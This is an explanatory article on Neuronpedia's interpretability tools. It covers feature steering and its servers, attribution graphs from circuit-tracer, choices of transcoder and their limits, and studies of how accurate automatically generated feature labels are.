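If the grass question had been the only test of the "green" features, feature A would have looked useless, so a failed attempt on one prompt is little evidence about other prompts. If suppressing an already active feature changes the answer, as with feature B, that is fairly good evidence that the model was using the feature for that answer. A success from turning up a feature is weaker evidence, because the strength may be far beyond anything that occurs naturally. It shows that the direction can produce the behaviour,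 but the model may normally produce it in some other way. A useful check is to upload a random vector of the same length and see whether it has a similar effect.

Comparing several features with one requires the same care. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), steering with three philosophy-related features at once put philosophical vocabulary into 32 of 36 replies about subjects such as recipes and engines. Steering with one of the three alone, at the same coefficient, did so in none of 45. But three directions at right angles add up to a vector about 1.7 times as long as one, so the combined steering was probably stronger. The steered replies also used a much narrower vocabulary. The experiment therefore does not establish that the features work only as a group.

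### The servers behind the page

Steering, like the test box, works only for models that Neuronpedia is currently running. For example, visitors can browse but not test the features from Han's *Gated SAE for Llama3-8B-Instruct*, though they can ask Neuronpedia for live tests. When the site added Llama 3.3 70B in November 2025, feature pages and some live tests worked before steering, which Neuronpedia enabled on 22 November.

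Scripts can make up to 240 steering requests an hour. Testing ten strengths on 24 prompts would use the full hourly limit, so the site suits exploration better than large experiments. Visitors can also steer features from inside an attribution graph.

The server software has to stop at a chosen point inside the model, read the activation and replace it, which ordinary chatbot software does not do. By January 2026, Neuronpedia used nnsight, a library from the National Deep Inference Fabric, to do this for gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Models differ in how their code names and arranges these points, and a companion library called nnterp made it easier to find the same points in different models.

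In August 2026, Neuronpedia announced its own replacement, interp-engine, which now runs steering and the site's other live tools. It builds on vLLM, a program for serving language models quickly, and gives access to 34 standard points in each model. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library on large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Throughput is the total text a server handles in a given time. In a direct comparison on the same model, with the Jacobian lens running, interp-engine ran about seven times faster and gave the same output. A single visitor would notice a difference closer to this sevenfold speedup, while the higher throughput lets the site raise its request limits and host larger models.

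Transformers is a slow baseline for this work, so the figures do not measure how much faster interp-engine is than nnsight. *vLLM-Lens*, another tool built on vLLM, was 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on a single GPU. Its April 2026 announcement said that a planned version of nnsight was expected to close that gap.

If the software changed the wrong activation, the steered reply might still look plausible, so the engine has to be checked for correctness as well as speed. Lin compared interp-engine's outputs with those of Transformers and other interpretability engines on more than 50 models. The comparison revealed several incorrect outputs in other engines, which Neuronpedia helped to fix. Lin does not name those engines or describe the errors in the announcement, so researchers who used them cannot tell from it whether their results need checking. The validation scripts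 are public, so anyone can rerun them.

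## How do hosted attribution graphs work, and what do they leave out?

A steering experiment shows how changing a feature affects the output, but not the steps that produce the effect. An attribution graph is meant to show those steps for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small research model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library that makes the same kind of graph for open models. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote the library, and Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia, where a visitor can enter a prompt and get a graph a few seconds later.

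### Building a graph

MLP layers are nonlinear, so the effect of one input depends on all the others, which makes influence hard to trace. Circuit-tracer avoids this problem by building a "replacement model", in which every MLP is replaced with a transcoder that uses sparse features to approximate the MLP's output.

Each transcoder makes small errors and passes them to the next, so the errors build up. With the largest set of transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model, the replacement model and the original agreed on the most likely next token for only 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident, which probably lowered the figure. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a small Qwen3 model on prompts from its own tasks, so the result depends heavily on the prompts and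 the model.

The program builds a separate "local" replacement model for each prompt to match the original model more closely. It runs the original model once and records the attention patterns (the heads' weights for each pair of tokens), the factors by which layers rescale their input, and the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's approximation. It then holds the patterns and factors fixed and adds the differences back as constants.

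The local model's output on that prompt is now identical to the original's. This match doesn't measure the quality of the transcoders because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the added constants supply whatever the transcoders fail to capture. In the graph, these constants appear as error nodes. The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens. Circuit-tracer includes the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

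With everything else fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each contribution is an edge, or arrow, in the graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the version for ordinary transcoders. For an edge from feature s to a later feature t:

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t), where w(s→t) = eₜ · (J dₛ)

Here aₛ is the strength of feature s on its token, dₛ is the direction it adds to the activations, and eₜ is the list of weights that feature t's encoder applies to the activations. The matrix J describes how a change in the activations at feature s's token and layer affects those at feature t's. Unlike the averaged matrix in the Jacobian lens, this J applies to one prompt and leaves out the MLPs, which the features replace.

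Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 6 and the weight w between it and a later feature is 0.5, so the edge is 3. If the later feature also receives 2 from another feature and −1 from an error node, its total input is 4, ignoring any learned constant. It becomes active if that total is above its threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program has to prune the graph. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If M is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is:

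B = M + M² + M³ + …

M covers direct connections, M² covers two-step routes, and so on. By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. On one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes, while a 95% threshold left 236. Because the program uses absolute values, a feature that suppresses the final answer counts as much as one that promotes it.

### From Dallas to Austin

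The best-known example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas. The model might first identify Texas and then its capital, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

In the viewer, hovering over a node displays its label. Clicking it lists the node's strongest incoming and outgoing connections, along with the feature's top activations and promoted tokens. The visitor typically works backwards from "Austin", pins the nodes that seem to matter, and groups those with similar roles into supernodes.

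Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, link to a saved graph on Neuronpedia that has 19 feature nodes in five supernodes:

| Supernode | Token where the features are active | Features | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | "capital" | 5 | 1 to 15 |
| state | "state" | 2 | 0 and 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 6 | 4 to 20 |
| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 2 | 18 and 19 |
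| capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 4 | 7 to 21 |

The last group includes the layer-21 feature that Neuronpedia's newer method labelled "cities". The graph suggests that "Dallas" activates the Texas features, which combine with the features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

Visitors can test this idea by steering a whole supernode from inside the graph. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports these results:

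| Change | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "capital" | Texas |
| Suppress "Texas" | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

Suppressing "capital" makes the model name the state instead of its capital, and suppressing "Texas" makes it name the capital of New York. If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, suppressing "Texas" should have made no difference. The California feature was not in the graph, so the visitor has to search for it, then choose a token and a strength.

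Lin calls this "pretty strong evidence" but not proof, and the size of the changes is one reason for caution. In a similar test, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. On a slightly reworded prompt, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and that of "Sacramento" rose to 30%. Such strong steering pushes the features well beyond their normal range and could overwhelm a second, direct route from Dallas to Austin.

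Some agreement between the graph and the test is also almost guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues note that suppressing a feature will nearly always affect the features directly connected to it as predicted, because the same fixed weights determine both the edge and the result. Effects further along the chain are the real test of the graph's predictions. The change from Austin to Albany is useful evidence because it comes at the end of the chain. Trying lower strengths and other cities would be a stricter test. Hanna and colleagues checked a second city, and the graph for Oakland contained a California feature where the first graph had a Texas feature.

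### Saving and uploading graphs

The URL of a saved graph contains the pinned nodes, the groups and their names, so anyone who opens it sees the author's interpretation as well as the graph. In the URL of the Dallas graph, for example, "20_15589_9" stands for feature 15589 in layer 20 on token 9, which is "Dallas".

Each graph is stored as JSON, a common text format for structured data. Lin based the layout on Anthropic's original files, with one schema for the graph and another for the details of its features. Researchers can upload graphs made with other libraries, models or transcoders and use the same viewer. Early examples include Goodfire's graph of GPT-2 Small and EleutherAI's graph of Gelu-4L, a small model. Visitors can also browse Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can't make new ones for that model.

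Neuronpedia's validator lists errors and missing fields in a graph file before upload. It checks only the format, so a graph whose edges were computed wrongly by another program could still pass and would look normal in the viewer. Since November 2025, visitors have been able to download a graph with its labels, which preserves what they saw if the site later replaces the labels.

### Replacement and completeness scores

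The same update added two scores below each subgraph. Both measure how much of the computation runs through features rather than error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them roughly as follows:

completeness = share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, with more influential nodes counting for more

replacement = share of the paths from the prompt to the output that never pass through an error node

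The shares depend on the strength of the edges, not their number. Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens and 20% from error nodes. Completeness is then 0.8 regardless of path length, but replacement falls as paths get longer, from 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with two steps to 0.33 with five. Replacement is the stricter score because a single error node disqualifies a whole path.

A low replacement score means much of the answer traces back to error nodes, so the graph may be missing the mechanism that matters. The model may still have answered well, and the visible features may still be relevant. If completeness is still high, the graph accounts for most individual steps but few complete paths from the prompt to the answer.

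A visitor's selection of nodes usually scores lower than the whole graph, because everything the visitor leaves out counts as error. A lower score is not always a problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their own selections, which often left out necessary but dull features, such as one that recognises a maths problem.

Scores from different sources are hard to compare. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both scores rose as conversations got longer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four types of transcoder on the same 100 prompts. The one with the worst reconstruction error had the second-best replacement score, because it used 452 active features per token instead of 360. Extra features provide more routes around the error nodes but give the reader more to interpret.

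The name "replacement score" is also misleading. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the score as a measure of reconstruction, and separately measures how closely the whole replacement model's predictions match the original's. A group of five organisations had found in August 2025 that these two measures can move in opposite directions.

### The joint report and the choice of transcoder

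The five organisations were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research. Their report, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, is on Neuronpedia. Four of the teams split the work of building and testing eleven types of transcoder, mostly on GPT-2.

The main choice is between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP, so each of its features writes only to that MLP's output. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The weight of an edge from such a feature therefore sums one term for each of these layers.

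Cross-layer graphs have shorter paths than per-layer graphs because they can merge information that models often repeat in layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph in *Circuit Tracing* had a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph merged them into features in the first layer. On another example prompt, completeness was nearly the same (0.80 for cross-layer and 0.78 for per-layer), but replacement was 0.61 for cross-layer and 0.37 for per-layer. These scores are what we would expect if the graphs differ mainly in the number of steps.

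The joint report's other comparisons were less clear-cut:

| What the teams compared | What they found |
|---|---|
| Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer generally did better, even with equal numbers of parameters, but per-layer was not dramatically worse |
| Rules for deciding which features are active | JumpReLU, a learned threshold, worked best for cross-layer transcoders, while keeping a fixed number of features needed less tuning |
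| Transcoders with an added linear shortcut | Lower reconstruction error, but no clear gain in replacement score on GPT-2 |
| Sparse training and later pruning | A combination worked best: train with 5 to 10 times as many active features as wanted, then prune |

The teams also fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to make the replacement model's predictions more like the original model's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, and the teams dropped the idea. Neither number directly measures whether the graph has the right mechanism, so it is hard to say whether this was the right decision.

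The shorter paths in cross-layer graphs can hide real steps. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other, which the cross-layer graph did not. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) studied the problem in a toy model of logical rules whose workings were known. The transcoders could rewrite a multi-step calculation as a sum of separate single steps with the same output, and the usual penalty for using many features encouraged this.

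In the Dallas example, this kind of rewriting would connect "Dallas" and "capital" straight to "Austin" and leave out Texas. It apparently didn't happen there, since Hanna and colleagues found a Texas feature with cross-layer transcoders too. But the ICML paper also has preliminary evidence that the two types of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits in real language models. For Gemma 2 2B, visitors can check this quickly with Neuronpedia's "Remix" button, which generates the graph again with the other type. If an important step disappears, they should be less confident in either version.

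### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes hide the most on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, scrambling the request's capitalization and spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal. This is a problem for safety researchers, who are often interested in strange prompts. The joint report also found that error nodes often hide the important part of a circuit.

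The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that it suppresses when it recognises a name. A reader needs to know these features were off to explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the graph doesn't show them by default. The researchers found them by comparing the graph with one for an invented person, Michael Batkin.

Each graph covers one prompt and usually one output token. The joint report calls such graphs "execution traces" because they can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not its general method of addition. Even a good trace can miss the larger pattern. Other researchers found evidence that models place numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show separate features for particular combinations of digits.

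Attribution graphs quickly become impractical as prompts get longer. With about 100 active features per token, a 64-token prompt has 6,400 feature nodes and up to 20 million connections between them. A prompt ten times as long could have about 2 billion connections. When Neuronpedia added Qwen3 4B in August 2025, it limited prompts to 64 tokens. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which used the library to study generated code, kept at most 8,192 feature nodes and skipped prompts of more than 550 characters.

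Larger models also need larger sets of transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for the 9B version. Circuit-tracer's makers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Neuronpedia has offered graphs only for smaller models. According to the joint report, the behaviours found in such small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku.

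Finally, two people can group the same nodes differently. In a graph about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues merged three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter mattered. For a prompt about electronics, their differences might matter. The researchers tried several automatic grouping methods and found none good enough. Later attempts include *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026).

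Supernodes also hide a weakness in the features. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A supernode called "say during" would therefore contain different features on different prompts, and a result from one prompt might not apply to another.

### Adding attention

Because attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt".

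Attribution graphs are worse at explaining answers to multiple-choice questions. Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the text after "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found that this problem made the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, offers a partial solution with its "complete replacement models", which the team's *Llamascopium* dates to February 2026. These models use transcoders for the MLPs and low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), a second kind of trained component, for the attention layers. Neuronpedia added graphs built with these models for Qwen3-1.7B in April 2026. The graphs show Lorsa features as triangles and transcoder features as circles.

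The new graphs can help to explain why a token attends to an earlier one. A head's attention score depends on pairs of features, with one from each token:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ mᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current token, bⱼ is the strength of feature j on the earlier token, and mᵢⱼ describes how much that pair raises or lowers attention. With 100 active features on each token, there are 10,000 pairs. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the viewer lists the top single features and the top pairs. For the Aunt Sally text, a useful result would be the pair "this word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt".

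An earlier OpenMOSS paper, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), traced this kind of copying in a two-layer model, but that model was too weak to show much else. Lin and colleagues made a new version of the Dallas graph with attention features, though their announcement includes no measurement of how much more of the answer it explains. Like transcoders, Lorsa features are a trained approximation, so they can miss things or use a different mechanism from the original model.

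### Do the graphs match the model?

Ameisen and colleagues tested the connections in their graphs by switching off features one at a time on 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effects. The graphs are good enough to help researchers choose which features to test, but individual connections can be wrong.

Long chains in an attribution graph deserve less trust than short ones because the local replacement model matches the original less closely over more layers. Making the same change to both models produced effects that pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each layer after that.

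Interventions on an addition problem were partly successful. Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

A transcoder can imitate a model's outputs while working differently inside, so matching outputs doesn't show that the mechanism is right. Anthropic's researchers constructed cases of this on the Transformer Circuits Thread, using a toy model that computes absolute values, a task two neurons can do exactly.

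*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the most direct test from that year, suggests that error nodes are part of the problem. It tested Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on matching verbs to subjects, and compared the predicted and real effects of 4,893 interventions on the model's preference for one verb form over the other. A variant that the paper calls the margin graph had a larger average error than either of two controls.

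The researchers then used the exact new strengths of the later features, but kept the part that the SAE had missed at its value from before the intervention. The predictions were still off by 0.269 on average, in a test that included effects as small as 0.034. Some of an intervention's effect must therefore pass through the part of the model that the features don't capture. The size of the error may not carry over to Neuronpedia's graphs, because the Pythia graphs used SAEs rather than transcoders and covered only two layers of the model. But Neuronpedia's graphs also treat error nodes as constants with no inputs, so they can't show this part of the effect either.

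## How accurate are automatically generated labels?

Readers of an attribution graph rely mostly on the labels on its nodes, so a wrong label can mislead them about how the model reached its answer. Nobody appears to have published a full audit of Neuronpedia's labels. In the closest study, between 30% and 57% of the site's labels passed a lenient test of whether they described what activates the feature, depending on the SAE. Other studies have tested labels that language models generated by similar methods.

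### Four ways a label can be wrong

A label is too broad if it covers texts that do not activate the feature. GPT-4 described one neuron in GPT-2 XL as responding to days of the week. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested this neuron and found it active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another.

A label is too narrow if it leaves out texts that activate the feature. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne discuss a feature of Gemma 2 2B that is labeled "The phrase 'so far'" but also activates on "thus far" and "to date".

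Some labels describe a feature's input correctly but miss its effect on the output. Neuronpedia's label for feature 5635, from an SAE on layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, is "References to political events and milestones". The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* lists "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening" as the inputs that activate it most. But the feature promotes the tokens "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year", so it seems to help the model write phrases like "election year". A visitor who strengthened it to get political text would probably get references to time. The label is also slightly too narrow, since a funeral is not usually a political event.

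Finally, a label can sound plausible even though the feature has no single meaning. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) broke down a description of neuron 2941 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B into separate conditions, which fell into several distinct groups. Any short label for this neuron must omit some groups or be vague enough to fit them all.

Two measures from information retrieval help to separate labels that are too broad from labels that are too narrow:

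precision = share of the texts matching the label that activate the feature

recall = share of the texts activating the feature that match the label

Broad labels tend to have low precision, and narrow labels tend to have low recall. Measuring a feature's effect on the model's output requires an experiment that changes the feature, because precision and recall don't capture that effect.

### GPT-4's explanations in 2023

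*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of OpenAI's best explanations for GPT-2 XL, picked at random from the about 1,700 that had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

To measure precision, one study had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, it searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the explanation. A manual check found more than 95% of the test sentences valid.

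The average precision was 0.64, meaning that about a third of the examples that matched an explanation did not activate the neuron. The average recall was 0.50, so half of the examples that activated the neuron did not match the explanation. The test counted any activation above zero, and recall would probably be higher if it had counted only strong ones. But the sample came from the highest-scoring explanations, and the rest were probably worse.

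A high simulation score does not guarantee high precision, because random passages rarely reveal that a label is too broad. The researchers give the example of a hypothetical neuron that activates on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages OpenAI used would contain it.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations identified neurons that affected the output. In one task, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". They replaced the activations of chosen neurons with their values from a prompt about another country, and checked whether the model then named that country's capital. On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as choosing at random. Choosing neurons by measuring their activity on the relevant words worked much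 better, which shows that the model had neurons that mattered for these tasks but GPT-4's explanations often failed to identify them.

Since then, most labels on hosted platforms have come to describe SAE features, and their wording has become stricter. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations in 2023 contained "related to", a phrase that makes it hard to decide what counts as an error. For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover only pizza ingredients or all Italian food.

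The poor results for GPT-2 XL also do not apply to every model and method. Goodfire's agent-written neuron descriptions did fairly well in its replacement test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But that test used a different model and measure, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from better labelling.

### A test of Neuronpedia's labels

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of describing a feature. For SAE features, the baseline was the existing Neuronpedia label, which GPT-4o mini had written from the passages that activated the feature most strongly. The researchers tested 4,160 features of Gemma 2 2B and 2,560 of Llama-3.1-8B. In a smaller check on 1,080 features, Neuronpedia's labels matched ones they generated themselves.

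In the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model containing it continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random features, and a language model then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

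The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed. "Between layers" means SAEs trained on the activations that one layer passes to the next, and "MLP" means SAEs trained on the activations of MLP layers.

| Evidence used for the description | Gemma, between layers: input / output | Gemma, MLP: input / output | Llama, between layers: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top passages (Neuronpedia's labels) | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 |
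| Promoted and suppressed tokens | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 |
| Tokens most affected by steering | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 |
| All three | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 |

The accuracy of Neuronpedia's labels depends heavily on the SAE. For Gemma's MLP features, the labels were barely better than guessing at predicting a feature's effect on the output. The Llama labels were much better on output than on input, so labels written from top-activating passages sometimes capture a feature's effect on the output.

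A correct label can fail the input test. If a feature is rare, all ten sentences may leave it inactive, and the label fails because the two averages are equal. Five short sentences may also lack the context that a feature needs. But the test is also lenient, since a label can pass if just one of the five sentences activates the feature. The output test is lenient because the two alternatives come from random features, so a vague label may be enough to pick the right texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this test's results are fairly noisy.

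Using all three kinds of evidence raised the input score for every SAE in the table. It also raised the output score by 14 to 16 points for the two kinds of Gemma features, though not for Llama. Since the same labelling model wrote all the descriptions, the improvement came from better evidence. Neuronpedia's newer methods include the promoted tokens, but not the results of steering.

The researchers compared labels from passages with labels from promoted and suppressed tokens for 100 Gemma features. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different parts of what the feature does, as with feature 5635. For another 23, the token-based label was more general, and for the remaining 13, the two had no clear connection. All 100 features had labels that passed both tests, so bad labels alone do not explain the disagreements.

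Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that some features have a meaning even when there is no activating text to base a label on. They took 1,850 Gemma features that appeared dead on Neuronpedia because no text in the sample had activated them, and generated up to 1,600 prompts for each, based on the tokens it promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the features from SAEs between layers, but only 9% of those from MLP SAEs. Most of the successful prompts were just the start-of-text marker followed by one token. Models process the start of a text unusually, so these features may rarely be active in ordinary writing.

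### Checking 50 labels by hand

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the labels for the first 50 features of one Gemma 2 2B SAE with labels they wrote themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the automatic labels using Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library, so the results apply to Neuronpedia only indirectly. They judged 19 of the 50 labels, or 38%, to have failed:

| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
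| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | "The phrase 'so far'" leaves out "thus far" |
| Feature mainly predicts the next token | 7 | Feature 11 predicts words related to applications, but the label describes its input |
| Factually wrong | 2 | Feature 36 responds to tokens ending in "u", but the label describes short substrings |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | Feature 44 has an 89-word list of days and times |

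Excluding the three labels that were only hard to read would lower the failure rate from 38% to 32%. Because the sample was only 50, the true value of the 38% rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%, even if these features are typical of the SAE. The judgements also depend on the researchers' standards, which included that labels be concise and mention any clear effect on the output.

Interpretability experts also described features using Neuronpedia's tools, including the test box and steering. On 27 features, their labels averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's. For example, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while an expert's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. The expert's label is more complete, but the scoring model seems to have applied it less accurately.

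One of the expert labels, which described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored below chance, although Parkhamchuk and Payne found it accurate when they tested it by hand. They note that the weaker activations, which make up over 98% of the total, are much noisier than the top passages. A label that covers this noise needs qualifications, which make it harder for a scoring model to classify passages.

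### Which scores catch a bad label?

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examine 18 ways of scoring labels. To illustrate the problem, they imagine a neuron in an image model that is active only on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap divided by union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
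| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall even though it is too broad, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision even though they are too narrow. The last column shows the number of pictures that both match the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. Only "pet" scores 1 on this measure.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two checks. In the first, they randomly removed half of the examples that a correct label covered. In the second, they added examples that the label should not cover. A reliable score should fall both times. Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap measure, F1 (which combines precision and recall), and the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Passing is a minimum requirement and does not prove that a score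 is always reliable.

Correlation passed only when calculated on a representative sample of inputs. It failed on a mixture of the strongest examples and random ones, which is how OpenAI and Transluce used it. Looking only at strongly activating examples also failed, because this measures only recall. Visitors who compare a label only with the top passages are also measuring only recall. If all the passages are about dogs, "animal" fits them as well as "dog" does.

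### Good scores for random models

Even an accurate label may not reveal anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of SAE on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights, which cannot predict text. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, which the researchers scored mainly by fuzzing.

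In many of these comparisons, trained and random models scored similarly. The results overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one. Scores fell to near chance only in a control version that gave each word a new random activation every time it appeared.

The control helps explain the result. A model with random weights still gives a word the same starting activation every time it appears, and its layers can preserve enough of this for an SAE to find a feature for that word. A label such as "the word 'bank'" may then be correct and earn a high score. In the control, the word has no consistent activation, so the SAE can't find a feature for it.

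Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of the trained models tended to be active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The usual scores did not show this difference, because a correct label for a single word can score as well as a correct label for an abstract concept.

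These results show that a high label score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. The labels may still have been right, and SAEs may still find something in trained models. To get better evidence about a word-specific feature on Neuronpedia, a visitor has to look at what the feature does, for example by suppressing it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in which the language model was fully trained but parts of the SAE were random. In one version for Gemma 2 2B, every feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Label accuracy averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE.

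This is less bad for SAEs than it sounds, because the SAE could still learn a great deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction that the SAE needs. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The SAE could also freely learn the encoder weights, which determine when each feature is active and therefore what its label should describe.

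A stricter version kept the encoder weights fixed at random values, so training could adjust only the SAE's thresholds and reconstruction directions. About 30% of those features still had label scores above 0.7. That is far below the normal SAE's average, but a single feature page can still show a fairly good score even if the encoder has learned nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check whether SAEs found the right ones. In the more realistic setting, where some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best type recovered 43%. All four mostly found the common ones. An SAE can therefore miss many of the concepts a model uses, and no labelling method can label a feature the SAE has missed. The researchers describe their findings as a criticism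 of how SAEs are evaluated, not as a verdict against the method.

### Feature absorption

An SAE can also find the right concept but miss some cases of it. Suppose a feature labeled "starts with S" is active on "sun", "seven" and "stone". Despite its label, it may be inactive on "short" if the SAE has a separate feature for that word, because the separate feature may also encode the fact that the word starts with S. Researchers call this feature absorption.

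Training encourages absorption because it penalises the SAE for using many features at once. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for everything else about "short". If both have length 1, the SAE can represent the word in two ways:

separate features: 1 × s + 1 × t, with a total strength of 2

one combined feature: 1.41 × (s + t) / 1.41, with a total strength of 1.41

Both give the same reconstruction if s and t are at right angles. The combined version uses one feature instead of two and has a lower total strength, so its penalty is lower. The general "starts with S" feature is still useful for other words, but it stops activating on "short".

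The label "starts with S" then looks correct, because it fits every example on the page and "short" is not among them. The other feature's label, "the word 'short'", is incomplete too. It describes what activates the feature but omits the information about the first letter that the feature's direction also carries.

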